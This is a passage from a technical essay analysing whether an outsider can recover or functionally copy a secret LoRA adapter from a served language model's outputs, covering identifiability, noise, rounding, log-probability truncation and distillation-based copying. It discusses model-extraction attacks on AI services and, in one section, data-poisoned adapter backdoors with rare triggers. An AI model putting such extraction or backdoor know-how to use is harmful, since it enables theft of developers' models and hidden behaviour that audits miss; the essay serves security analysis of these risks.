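The same can happen on the output side. Suppose that adding any multiple of a vector u to the matrix's output, at any position and on any prompt, leaves the logits unchanged. Then ΔW and ΔW + ucᵀ are indistinguishable from the outputs for every vector c. Adding usᵀ to B, where s holds any r numbers, gives an alternative of rank at most 8, because (B + usᵀ)A differs from BA only along u. In the running example, each discarded direction again leaves 8 numbers that an outsider can't recover. If prompts missed 100 input dimensions and later layers discarded 100 output dimensions, an outsider would be unable to recover 8 × 200 = 1,600 of the 65,472 degrees of freedom, about 2.4 per cent.

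If the adapter was trained with plain gradient descent, an outsider can correctly guess that the hidden part of B is zero. B starts at zero, and its gradient is ghᵀAᵀ, whose columns are multiples of g. If the logits don't depend on u, then g has no component along u, so B never gains one. The same guess would usually be wrong for A, which starts from random numbers.

A direction is invisible in this way only if the later layers discard it on every prompt. On a single prompt, the Jacobian always has at least one direction with no effect, because the final RMSNorm removes changes in the length of its input vector. That direction is the direction of the input vector itself, which differs between prompts, so a change that has no effect on one prompt will usually affect the outputs on another.

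*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a large space of changes to the residual stream is invisible in the outputs. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. An adapter on a matrix that writes to the stream also adds a vector, but one that depends on the prompt. The paper proves that, to first order, adding a vector from the null space of the Jacobian (the directions it sends to zero) leaves the logits unchanged, so outputs cannot determine the steering vector. The proof uses one null space for all prompts, although the Jacobian changes with the prompt. If two null spaces each fill less than half of the dimensions, they will in general share only the zero vector.

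Their measurements don't establish how large the shared null space is. They report effective ranks between 57 and 63 in three layers of a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions, and between 116 and 139 in a Qwen model with 2,048. They describe the remaining dimensions, about nine in ten, as inert. But they computed these ranks from activations rather than Jacobians, and they used only 200 prompts, so the measured rank couldn't exceed 200 in any model.

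Their logit measurements suggest the opposite. Steering Llama towards formality moved the logits by a distance of 119, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 64. For truthfulness in Qwen, the perpendicular vector moved the logits by 118, slightly more than the original vector's 113. An outsider who saw logits could easily detect changes of this size. The two kinds of steering were similar only in the scores that classifiers gave the generated text for traits such as formality. The results therefore support the sceptics if the outsider sees only text, but hardly at all if the outsider sees logits.

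### Khilar's equal-output examples

Khilar's toy model gives the clearest demonstration of exact invisibility. It consists of a feed-forward block with a residual connection, followed by normalisation and an output layer:

g = norm(x + W₂ tanh(W₁x))

The vectors x and g have h = 64 entries and the block has m = 32 neurons, so the first-layer matrix W₁ has 32 × 64 = 2,048 parameters. Khilar generates every input from k = 8 numbers through a fixed linear map, which confines x to an 8-dimensional subspace. The action of W₁ on the other 56 dimensions, which accounts for 32 × 56 = 1,792 parameters, or 87.5 per cent, therefore never affects the outputs. When Khilar changed W₁ in these directions by a matrix with a Frobenius norm of about 42, the logits changed by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

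Other versions of the toy model also give the same outputs. Khilar adds two neurons with identical input weights and opposite output weights. They cancel exactly, so a block with 34 neurons gives the same outputs as one with 32. Replacing the 8 numbers that generate the inputs with invertible combinations of them also leaves the set of possible outputs unchanged. Khilar concludes that the attack by Carlini and colleagues stops at the output layer because the outputs lack the information about what lies beneath it, not because nobody has found the right technique.

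That is a strong conclusion to draw from a single-author toy study. Khilar states that the identifiability results rest on classical theory and leaves open whether an impossibility theorem holds for realistic architectures. The 87.5 per cent figure equals (64 − 8)/64, so it follows directly from the decision to confine the inputs to 8 dimensions and doesn't estimate anything in a real transformer.

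Knowing the base model removes several of these ambiguities. The outsider knows the number of neurons, which rules out a version with 34. They can also compute x for every prompt, which fixes the coordinates of the inputs. The ambiguity about the unreached directions remains, because knowing W₁ before fine-tuning gives no information about how the update acts on them.

A low-rank constraint reduces the amount of hidden information but can still leave most of an adapter hidden. A rank-one update to Khilar's 32×64 matrix has 32 + 64 − 1 = 95 degrees of freedom. Each of the 56 dimensions that the activations don't reach hides one of them, so 59 per cent are invisible. If the activations in real transformers were confined this tightly, an outsider would miss most of an adapter however low its rank.

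The real-model evidence that Khilar discusses suggests a much smaller gap. When Carlini and colleagues applied their attack to GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, it returned 757 dimensions. Khilar reproduces this kind of shortfall in the toy model by confining the activations. A similar gap of 11 dimensions at the input of a rank-8 adapter on a 768×768 matrix would hide 88 of the adapter's 12,224 degrees of freedom. The 11 dimensions may also be present but very weak, since the attack counts only dimensions that stand out from numerical error.

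### How noise grows in weak directions

An outsider can measure a weak direction, but only at a price. Add noise to the linear system from the first-order approximation:

y = Mθ + ε

Here θ = vec(ΔW), y holds the observed output differences, and ε is random noise with variance s² in each measurement, independent across measurements. The singular value decomposition writes M as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the vectors uᵢ are perpendicular to each other and have length one, as do the vectors vᵢ. Multiplying both sides by uᵢᵀ isolates one direction of the unknown update:

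uᵢᵀy = σᵢ(vᵢᵀθ) + uᵢᵀε

To estimate vᵢᵀθ, the outsider divides by σᵢ, and this also divides the noise by σᵢ. The standard error is s/σᵢ. If they send every query N times and average the answers, it becomes

s / (σᵢ√N)

so reaching a standard error of δ takes N = s²/(σᵢ²δ²) repetitions. The singular value enters as a square. If the prompts excite one direction 100 times more weakly than another, meaning that its singular value is 100 times smaller, the outsider needs about 10,000 times as many queries to measure it with equal accuracy.

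For example, suppose an outsider can observe ΔWh directly, as in the best case for a last-layer adapter, and wants to estimate the top row (0.3, −0.1) of the 2×2 update. Their two prompts give the activations (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), and each observation has a standard error of 0.01. Averaging the two results gives the first entry as 0.3 ± 0.007. To estimate the second entry, they subtract one result from the other and divide by 0.02, which gives −0.1 ± 0.7, an error seven times the size of the entry. Reducing that error to 0.007 would take 10,000 repetitions of each prompt.

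No cleverer calculation avoids this cost without extra assumptions. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, limits the accuracy of every unbiased method, that is, every method whose errors average to zero. When the noise is normally distributed, the bound is

Cov(θ̂) ≥ s²(MᵀM)⁻¹

where θ̂ is the estimate and the inequality means that its variance in every direction is at least as large as the right-hand side gives. In the direction vᵢ, this is σᵢ⁻²s², exactly what the simple division achieves. If σᵢ is zero the inverse does not exist, and no unbiased method has a finite variance in that direction. Exact invisibility is the limiting case of a weak signal.

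Low rank improves the bound. Only changes in the tangent space count, so let T be a matrix whose 65,472 columns are perpendicular directions of length one that span this space. The bound becomes

Cov(θ̂) ≥ s²T(TᵀMᵀMT)⁻¹Tᵀ

and what matters is the smallest singular value of MT, which is never smaller than that of M. The local identifiability test only asks whether this value is zero. Its size tells the outsider how many queries they need.

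Low rank can greatly reduce the estimation error. In the last-layer case, if the outsider has already learned the eight output directions from strongly excited inputs, they need only 8 numbers instead of 4,096 to learn how ΔW acts on one weak input direction. The total squared error then falls by a factor of 512. But it falls by the same factor for every input direction, so a direction that is 100 times weaker than another still takes 10,000 times as much data to learn equally well.

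A biased method can do better than the bound by assuming that the adapter is small in the weak directions and setting it to zero there. The resulting estimate is stable, but the zeros are a guess. Li and colleagues did something similar when they discarded the least reliable directions in their attack on shuffled activations. Averaging does not remove errors that are the same every time, such as the second-order terms that the linear approximation omits, and in a weak direction these can easily exceed the signal.

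### How weak the weak directions are

Researchers have measured how unevenly activations fill the available dimensions, but seldom to study adapters. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activation vectors from each of several places in Llama-3.1-8B and other models. For each collection, they computed an effective rank by scaling the singular values to sum to one and taking the exponential of their entropy. The effective rank equals the full dimension when all the singular values are equal, and it falls as a few come to dominate.

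The effective rank was about 90 per cent of the full dimension for the residual stream and about 60 per cent for the outputs of the attention blocks. In the middle layer of Llama, every singular value of the residual stream was more than 1 per cent of the largest. The weakest direction in the stream was therefore less than 100 times weaker than the strongest, and identifying it would take less than 10,000 times as much effort. In the attention outputs, 25.3 per cent of the singular values were below 1 per cent of the largest.

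The attention figure overstates the difficulty for an outsider. An adapter on the attention output projection takes as input the combined outputs of the heads, before the projection acts on them. Wang and colleagues trace much of the low effective rank to the projection, which compresses those vectors further. The adapter adds ΔWh to the projection's result, so this compression doesn't affect ΔWh.

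*ReasonCACHE* (2026) gives some evidence that training uses directions the base model barely uses. In most heads of the final layer, fewer than half of the dimensions held 90 per cent of the variance of the value vectors. Trained prefixes are learned vectors that the model attends to as if they came from earlier text, and 80 per cent of their size lay outside that main subspace. Prefixes are not LoRA adapters, but the result is a reason not to assume that a secret update stays in the directions the base model mainly uses.

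The measurements depend considerably on the prompts. For the residual stream of Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of 2,000 on code and 3,140 on a Chinese dataset, out of 4,096. An outsider who sends only one kind of text could wrongly conclude that the model never uses a direction because it rarely uses it on that text.

Variance can be far more concentrated than these effective ranks suggest. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90 per cent of the residual stream's variance after the third block. Wang and colleagues give an effective rank of 656 for a middle layer of the same model, but they exclude unusually large activations and compute the rank from singular values rather than their squares. Both choices reduce the influence of a few dominant directions.

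Those dominant directions often come from "massive activations", extremely large vectors that tend to appear at the first token. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), a single one can make one singular value dominate the activation matrix, even in longer contexts. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't hinder someone estimating the adapter from outputs, because accuracy in a weak direction depends on that direction's own singular value, not on the largest. RMSNorm also brings every token's vector to a similar size before it reaches the query, key, value and feed-forward matrices. In low-precision arithmetic, large values do reduce accuracy, because rounding error grows with the size of the numbers.

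The output can depend on directions along which the activations vary little. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions of GPT-2's activations raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Pushing activations along the eight highest-variance directions moved the output about a fifth as much as pushing them along eight random ones. *Variance Is Not Importance* found that the output was about equally sensitive to all 768 dimensions, averaged over tokens.

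A part of the adapter's update of the form uvᵀ reads the direction v from the input h and writes the direction u to the output. The size of its effect on the logits is |Ju| × |vᵀh|, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to that output. Low variance at the input makes the second factor small, but low variance at the output need not make the first one small. The logits can also be equally sensitive to every dimension and still be unaffected by some directions. For example, a logit that depended only on the sum of all 768 entries would be equally sensitive to each entry, but 767 independent directions would have no effect on it.

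### Prompts are made of tokens

Sarangi and colleagues prove their finite-probe theorem only for almost any choice of real-valued probes, and a constructed example shows that the exceptions can include every prompt. Let a vocabulary have three tokens, which the model represents by the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and let an adapter with one parameter θ change the output by

θx(x − 1)(x − 2)

A single probe at x = 0.5 gives 0.375θ, which reveals θ. But all three tokens give zero, so an outsider who can send only tokens learns nothing about θ.

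Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, show that this gap between tokens and real vectors exists inside transformers. Prompts are finite sequences of tokens, so they can produce only a countable set of activations. They call the rest of the space holes, and prove that adding a steering vector almost surely moves an activation into a hole, where no prompt can reproduce it exactly. Even if someone chooses the vector so that the steered activation matches another prompt's at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next. So an outsider generally can't write a prompt that places a chosen vector at the adapter's input.

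This means the theorem does not apply here, but it is a weaker objection to recovery than it seems. In the linear approximation, recovery depends on whether the activations span the space, and a set of 4,096 linearly independent vectors spans 4,096 dimensions even though the set has zero volume. The local identifiability test also avoids the problem, because its "almost every" refers to adapters, not prompts, and adapter weights are real-valued, apart from rounding.

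Longer prompts reveal some of what the restriction to discrete tokens hides. On a one-token prompt, the attention softmax has only one score, so the attention weight is always one. An adapter on the query or key projection therefore has no effect on the output, whatever its size. Sarangi and colleagues use this in their method for attention layers. They first send one-token probes to learn the value and output matrices together, then longer probes to learn the combined query-key matrix.

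Llama 3's outputs on one-token prompts also carry only partial information about an adapter on the output projection. The model's 32 attention heads share 8 sets of value vectors, so with only one token to attend to, each group of four heads outputs the same 128 numbers. The output projection's 4,096 inputs then contain only 1,024 independent numbers. The missing 3,072 dimensions would make 24,576 of a rank-8 adapter's 65,472 degrees of freedom undetectable. With a second token, the four heads can weight the tokens differently, so their outputs no longer coincide.

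Longer prompts also produce far more activations in the deeper layers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token prompts, and nearly all of them give different vectors there. But in the first layer, the vectors that enter the query, key and value matrices depend only on the token, because a Llama model applies position information after the query and key projections. There are about 100,000 such vectors however long the prompt is, and a longer prompt only combines them in new ways. If they all lack a component in some direction, or if a normalisation step removes it, a longer prompt makes no difference.

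### Rounding, truncated scores and text

Low-precision arithmetic can remove part of an adapter before anyone queries the model. Most large models use BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If the developer adds ΔW to the base weights and stores the result in BF16, rounding can erase entries of ΔW smaller than about 0.00006. The served model no longer contains those entries, so no outsider could recover them. Rounding can also erase small changes to activations. For example, adding 0.003 to a residual-stream entry of exactly 1 gives 1.

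Rounding also makes the computation depend on details outside the model. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on the hardware and the number of requests processed together. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. The standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test across the 12 settings was 9.15 percentage points with BF16 and zero with 32-bit numbers.

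One of their examples shows how large the error in a logit can be. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, it gave them 46.64 and 46.65 per cent. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so this difference changed by 0.125 between the runs. Neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit would account for the change.

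When logits are rounded to steps of 0.125, an adapter effect of 0.001 usually doesn't change the rounded value, and repeating the same computation gives the same result. Varying the prompt helps because it changes how far the logit is from the next rounding boundary. If rounding errors are spread evenly over a step and independent across prompts, their standard deviation is 0.125/√12, or about 0.036. Averaging over about 1,300 varied prompts would reduce the standard deviation of the mean error to 0.001, the size of the effect. Output rounding therefore acts like noise when the inputs vary enough, but averaging can't recover an entry that was lost when the developer stored the weights.

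Deployed services also add fluctuations. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and received log-probabilities that varied around an average. Other customers' requests in the same batch or a change of GPU between requests can cause this variation. Averaging reduces it but doesn't remove a constant difference between the provider's machines and the one on which the outsider runs the base model. That constant difference becomes part of every output difference the outsider measures. The outsider could avoid this problem if the provider also served the unmodified base model on the same equipment.

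Chauvin and colleagues also measured how easily such noise hides fine-tuning. They created 58 variants of each of five open models and tried to tell them from the originals using 10 responses to one short prompt, "x". Their method, which averages log-probabilities, could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but every method they tried had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. Recovering an adapter is harder than detecting it, because all of its effects must be visible rather than just one. However, these adapters had at most 512 training steps on one example each, and an outsider with the base model could choose much more revealing prompts.

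Truncation limits how much each response contributes. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities at all, and these gave only the top 5 to 20. If the adapter changes the logits by Δz, the log-probability of token i changes to first order by

Δzᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼΔzⱼ

where pⱼ is the base model's probability for token j. The outsider can still compute the coefficients, so each visible log-probability remains a usable linear equation. But twenty of them per scored token, instead of 4,096, raise the minimum from 16 to 3,274 scored tokens, and five raise it to 13,095. A long response scores many tokens, so the number of queries can be smaller. Different prompts bring different tokens into the top 20, which prevents truncation from hiding the same directions every time.

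With text alone, the outsider loses the numerical values. If the service always returns the most probable token, a small change in the logits has no effect unless two tokens are nearly tied. If it samples, the outsider has to estimate each probability by repeating the prompt. When a token has probability p, a small change δ in its logit alters the probability by p(1 − p)δ. After N samples, the outsider therefore knows the logit with a standard error of

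1/√(Np(1 − p))

In the earlier example, where the token has a probability of 10 per cent, 90,000 samples therefore give its logit with a standard error of about 0.011. Matching that accuracy for a direction that the prompts excite 100 times more weakly would take 900 million samples.

Experiments on detection show a similar loss. Chauvin and colleagues compared their own test, which uses log-probabilities, with a text-based one. The text-based test reliably detected the removal of weights, chosen at random or by size, only when half of them were gone. Their own test could do so when one weight in 1,024 was gone. Over all types of change, the text-based test had an AUC of 0.670 and the log-probability test had 0.915, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

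### What better queries can repair

An outsider can search for prompts whose activations have a large component along a direction that is weak in ordinary text. This search requires no queries to the service, because the outsider can run the base model on their own machine. Increasing the component tenfold cuts the number of queries needed by a factor of 100. The outsider can also choose the whole set of prompts to make the smallest singular value of MT as large as possible, then use most of their repetitions on the directions that remain weak.

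Searching for better prompts and repeating queries can overcome noise, but neither helps if no prompt produces activations with any component along a direction. An outsider can seldom be certain that this is the case. LayerNorm's missing direction follows from its formula, but in most cases the outsider knows only that none of the prompts they tried reached a direction, and there are too many prompts to try them all.

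Adapters in several layers make it harder to judge which parts affect the outputs. From the base model, we can work out which activations its own layers can produce, but a secret adapter in a lower layer can push activations in a direction that the base model never reaches. Part of an adapter in a higher layer may then affect the served model's outputs, even though every calculation on the base model suggests that it has no effect.

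A direction that no prompt can reach has no influence on any answer, so losing information about it wouldn't affect a customer. Directions that ordinary text reaches only weakly can matter much more. Suppose a developer trains an adapter to respond to one unusual phrase, which produces a component of 1 along some direction where ordinary text produces 0.01. Someone who knows the phrase sees the effect at once, but measuring it equally well with ordinary text would take about 10,000 times as many queries.

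## Why copying the adapter's behaviour may be enough

Someone who wants to offer the same service as the developer may not care about directions that ordinary text barely reaches. They can attach a new adapter to the public base model and train it until its outputs match the service's. *JudgeStealer* (2026) classes this as functionality extraction rather than component extraction, which aims to recover the weights.

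### Matching outputs instead of weights

Let f be the served model and f_θ the base model with a trial adapter θ. The outsider looks for the θ that minimises

Σ_x L(f(x), f_θ(x))

where the sum runs over the prompts they sent and L measures how far apart two outputs are, for example the squared difference between logits. The secret weights appear nowhere in this formula, so any θ that makes the sum small will do. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, use this objective with an added penalty on θ, and they make no attempt to recover the factors B and A. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. As *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) explains, the aim is to find different parameters that compute the same function.

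Noise affects a copy of the adapter's behaviour much less than an estimate of its weights. In the linear approximation, the weight error in a direction with singular value σᵢ is s/σᵢ, which is large when σᵢ is small. But the effect of this error on the outputs for the prompts used in the fit is σᵢ times the error, which is only s. For a least-squares fit with p identifiable unknowns and N measurements, the average variance of the fitted outputs is s²p/N, whatever the singular values. In the running example, ten times as many equations as degrees of freedom would reduce this variance to about a tenth of the noise variance in one measurement.

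The earlier attempt to estimate the row (0.3, −0.1) from the activations (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) had an error of 0.7 in the second entry, which makes it useless as an estimate of that weight. On either of those activations, however, the error is multiplied by 0.01, and the predicted output is accurate to about 0.01. On an activation of (1, 1), the correct output is 0.2 and the prediction would typically be off by 0.7.

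If the new adapter has the same form as the secret one, the outputs are exact, and the prompts are sufficient to determine the update, then matching the outputs perfectly also recovers ΔW up to symmetries. In practice, the outsider stops training when the copy is good enough, which can happen long before the weights match.

### Copies of image classifiers

The experiments in *StolenLoRA* used ViT-Base, an image transformer. Its base model was public, and rank-4 adapters specialised it for five datasets covering birds, everyday objects, indoor scenes, food and flowers. The outsider knew the class names but had none of the training images. A language model turned the names into detailed descriptions, and an image generator produced synthetic pictures from them. The outsider then trained a new rank-4 adapter on the victim's answers to 10,000 queries.

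The simplest version used the synthetic images without selecting among them. A second version made fewer queries by using each image's class name as a provisional label. It queried the victim only about images where the copy's prediction differed from that label or had less than 95 per cent confidence, starting with the least confident predictions.

The reported success rate is the copy's test accuracy divided by the victim's. The highest was 96.60 per cent, from the second version on indoor scenes, where the copy classified 82.61 per cent of images correctly and the victim 85.52 per cent. The abstract suggests that this rate holds "even in cross-backbone scenarios", where the copy and the victim have different base models, but the results table lists it under the same base model. With different base models, the second version's rate ranged from 48.90 per cent on food to 76.09 per cent on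 indoor scenes.

Knowing the base model therefore appears to help a great deal, although the experiment doesn't isolate this advantage. The substitute base was trained on a smaller set of images and by a different method, so it may also have been a worse starting point for these tasks.

A ratio of accuracies doesn't measure how often two models agree. The victim and the best copy could have agreed on as few as 68 per cent of the indoor scenes, if they made mistakes on different images, or on as many as 97 per cent. *StolenLoRA* reports no comparison of weights either, although it could have included one for the same-base experiments. The results support the claim that an outsider can reproduce much of an adapter's usefulness, but they provide no evidence about whether the outsider came close to recovering ΔW.

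Less informative answers made the copy less accurate but did not prevent copying. With the same base, the simplest version's accuracy on birds fell from 75.35 to 67.00 per cent when the victim returned only its top label instead of probabilities.

### Copies of language-model adapters

*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for language models. It reports copying rank-4 adapters on RoBERTa-large, an older text model used as a classifier. The paper studies secure fine-tuning, in which one party owns the adapter and another owns the training examples. Existing protocols hide the examples from the adapter's owner but show the data owner some results computed with the adapter. The data owner can train an adapter of the same shape to reproduce those results.

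Xie and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original chose the same label. For film-review sentiment, activations from one batch of 32 examples gave 99.2 per cent agreement. Logits from one batch gave 93.2 per cent under a protocol called PrivTuner, and adding 512 public sentences to the batch raised this to 97.8 per cent.

These percentages need a baseline, because two models trained for the same task often agree anyway. A model that the data owner trained independently on their own examples agreed with the original on 90.6 per cent of the reviews. It therefore disagreed on 9.4 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for the copy trained on logits with the extra sentences. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the independent model reached 72.4 per cent agreement. A copy trained on the logits of a single batch reached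 only 66.7 per cent, but adding the extra sentences raised this to 87.8 per cent.

A copy can closely imitate the adapter on a task even when there is too little data to determine the adapter's weights. The sentiment task has two labels, so 544 sentences give 1,088 logits. The adapter covered 16 matrices of size 1024×1024, which at rank 4 have 16 × 4 × (1024 + 1024 − 4) = 130,816 degrees of freedom, about 120 for every logit. That is too few logits to determine a general adapter of this size, but they were enough to train a copy that nearly always chose the same label. However, choosing between two labels is a much easier test than reproducing a chatbot's replies, and the data owner also knew the adapter's rank and location.

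Yao and colleagues copied adapted BERT models on a three-label task, using full logits, and varied what the outsider assumed about the adapter. The copies' agreement with the originals averaged 81 per cent when the outsider first inferred the type of adaptation from the outputs, and 77 per cent when the outsider deliberately trained the wrong type. Using the wrong type made only a modest difference to how well the outsider could copy the adapter's behaviour.

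Copying a small adapter does not always succeed, and it can take a lot of training. Another of their experiments, which gave every method the same number of queries, had much poorer results. Agreement ranged from 33 to 56 per cent, where random guessing among three labels would give about 33. The best method first trained a separate full model on the victim's outputs and then converted it into an adapter, which took about 4.5 times as much training as fitting an adapter directly.

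A copy trained only on text can learn to solve the same tasks as the original without learning to answer in the same way. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 responses from a 70-billion-parameter one. The copy trained on the full responses averaged 61.10 per cent accuracy across six benchmarks, and the copy trained on short answers extracted from them averaged 61.05 per cent. But they scored 0.337 and 0.073 on a measure of similarity to the larger model's text. More data didn't always help, since the first copy's similarity score fell sharply with 10,000 responses. These experiments copied a whole model into a smaller one, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about adapters, but the distinction between accuracy and similarity applies to adapters too.

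### Learning about the training data without the weights

Some questions about an adapter can be answered without ΔW or a copy of its behaviour. For example, *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* predicted the subject area of an adapter's training data more accurately from outputs than from weights. The study used 36 rank-16 adapters for an 800-million-parameter Qwen model, two for each of 18 datasets from five areas: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. In each test, a classifier trained on the adapters for 17 datasets predicted the area of the remaining dataset.

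This doesn't establish that outputs work better than weights. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, which allow for each pair of adapters sharing training data, run from 42 to 86 per cent for outputs and from 19 to 64 per cent for weights. Using the weights may therefore have been no better than guessing.

The weight-based classifier also used only summary statistics, such as the size of each update and its largest singular values, and not the directions in which the update acts. Someone who has ΔW and the base model can run the adapted model and compute every output feature, so the full weights can't contain less information than the outputs. Removing all features based on token probabilities left the accuracy unchanged, so an outsider could make a reasonable guess about the subject area from generated text alone.

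### Untested inputs and hidden triggers

A copy that agrees with the original on one set of inputs may not agree on others. *StolenLoRA* tested this by giving the outsider the victim's own training images and training a copy on a different base model. The copy's predictions matched the victim's more closely on test images from the same dataset than on unrelated images. The paper attributes this gap to the difference in base models, so a copy built on the same base might diverge less.

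Rare triggers are harder to detect than a general loss of similarity. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that someone who poisons the training data can reliably give an adapter a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. Suppose one in a million of the outsider's prompts would contain the trigger by chance. Then 10,000 queries have a 99 per cent chance of missing it, in which case the copy has no example of the response to learn from. Testing the copy wouldn't help much either. If it matched the original on 10,000 new random prompts, the outsider could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the two disagree on less than about 0.03 per cent of such prompts.

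Developers can also plant triggers to prove ownership. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRA-FP, which trains an adapter to give a chosen response to a secret trigger. A copy made from ordinary prompts could lack that response. That would help someone hide the copying, but an auditor who relied on the copy would miss evidence in the original.

With accurate weights, an outsider could compute the response to a phrase they had never sent to the service. But estimating those weights from ordinary prompts requires accuracy in the same weakly excited directions that the copy gets wrong, so recovering the weights is better than copying here only if the outsider can overcome the weak excitation.

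### When the update itself matters

A functional copy can't establish where the served weights came from. The copy's weights come from the outsider's training run, so you couldn't learn anything reliable about the service by comparing them with a suspected source file. Similar behaviour could mean that someone had stolen the file, copied its outputs or trained independently on the same data. In the fingerprinting study, two adapters trained on the same data with different random seeds behaved so similarly that a classifier could identify their dataset from their outputs 94 per cent of the time.

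Outputs can still provide evidence about origin when an investigator already has a candidate adapter. Yao and colleagues compared services running the same private adapter with services whose adapters had the same task, base model and rank but came from independent training runs. Using full logits, their method separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.940. At a threshold that caught 95 per cent of true matches, it wrongly matched 10 per cent of the other pairs. The test included only five adapters. Another output-based test, DuFFin, was less reliable in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, where it didn't consistently score copied models above unrelated ones.

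Inspecting an adapter for undisclosed abilities is a clearer case for having ΔW. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, studied adapters that teach image generators a particular person, character or style. Their method starts from the singular value decomposition of ΔW, which gives the size of its response to an input h:

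|ΔWh|² = Σⱼ σⱼ²(vⱼᵀh)²

The adapter responds most strongly to inputs aligned with the directions vⱼ that have the largest singular values. The method searches for prompts that produce such inputs, without generating images, and then generates images only for a shortlist. Its images had an average distance of 0.114 from the hidden concept, where zero would be a perfect match, compared with 0.383 for the best competing method that searched through outputs and, like this one, was not told the concept. Qiu and colleagues adapted the competing methods from other tasks, and their own method also compares images in its second stage, so access to the weights may not explain the whole difference. A functional copy would be a poor substitute in this search, because its directions depend on the prompts used to train it and could omit the concept the inspector is looking for.

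Someone with a copy of the adapter can run the copied service, merge the copy into the base model or pass it on as a small file, all without the original ΔW. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, the copied adapters took up 10.2 MB, while the separate full models took up 268 to 439 MB. Combining a copy with a second adapter is less predictable, because the second adapter can produce activations that the base model never did. The copy and the original may respond differently to those activations, even if they agreed on every earlier prompt.

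## Which different weights give identical outputs

Whether an outsider has recovered the adapter depends on which weights count as the same adapter. Weights that give the same outputs on every prompt are equivalent, and no one can tell them apart by querying the model. Some equivalences come from the way LoRA stores an update, and others from the surrounding transformer.

### Different factors, same update

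For any invertible r×r matrix M,

(BM⁻¹)(MA) = BA

so the factors BM⁻¹ and MA give exactly the same update as B and A. The special cases listed in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* are permutations, rotations, rescalings and shears. A diagonal M multiplies each row of A by some number and divides the matching column of B by it. A permutation reorders the rows of A and the columns of B together, and a rotation mixes them. A shear adds a multiple of one row of A to another and corrects for this in B.

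The 2×2 example has rank one, so M is a single nonzero number. With M = 10, the factors (1, 2)ᵀ and (0.3, −0.1) become (0.1, 0.2)ᵀ and (3, −1), and their product stays the same. Doubling the scaling constant α and halving B also leaves the outputs unchanged.

M has r² entries, which is the 64 subtracted from the count of degrees of freedom in the running example. If the update has rank 8, any two pairs of factors with the same product are related by some M, so there are no other alternatives. If its rank is lower, there are more. For example, if training used only seven of the eight available directions, one column of B could be zero, and the matching row of A could then contain any 4,096 numbers.

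*LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that M cannot change the projections onto the column space of B and the row space of A. The eight-dimensional spaces that the adapter writes to and reads from are therefore properties of the update itself, but the individual columns of B and rows of A are not. Most of the freedom to change them would disappear if there were a nonlinear function between A and B, which ordinary LoRA lacks. The TopKLoRA variant applies a ReLU there and keeps only the k largest results, which leaves only permutations and one positive rescaling of everything.

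### A standard form for the update

The singular value decomposition gives each update a standard description that doesn't depend on the factors:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) computes this form without building the full matrix. It writes B as Q_B R_B and Aᵀ as Q_A R_A, where each Q has perpendicular columns of length one and each R is a small r×r matrix. The singular value decomposition of R_B R_Aᵀ, which is only 8×8 in the running example, gives the singular values, and multiplying its left and right singular vectors by Q_B and Q_A respectively gives uₖ and vₖ. The amount of computation grows with (m + n)r² instead of mnr, a 256-fold reduction in the running example.

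If all eight singular values are distinct and nonzero, only the sign of each pair (uₖ, vₖ) remains free, because (−uₖ)(−vₖ)ᵀ = uₖvₖᵀ. This leaves 2⁸ = 256 versions, and a convention such as making the largest entry of each uₖ in absolute value positive selects one. The 2×2 example has σ = 0.707, u = (0.447, 0.894) and v = (0.949, −0.316).

If two singular values are equal, say σ₁ = σ₂, then rotating u₁ and u₂ within their plane and applying the same rotation to v₁ and v₂ leaves the update unchanged. The update therefore determines only the plane that each pair spans.

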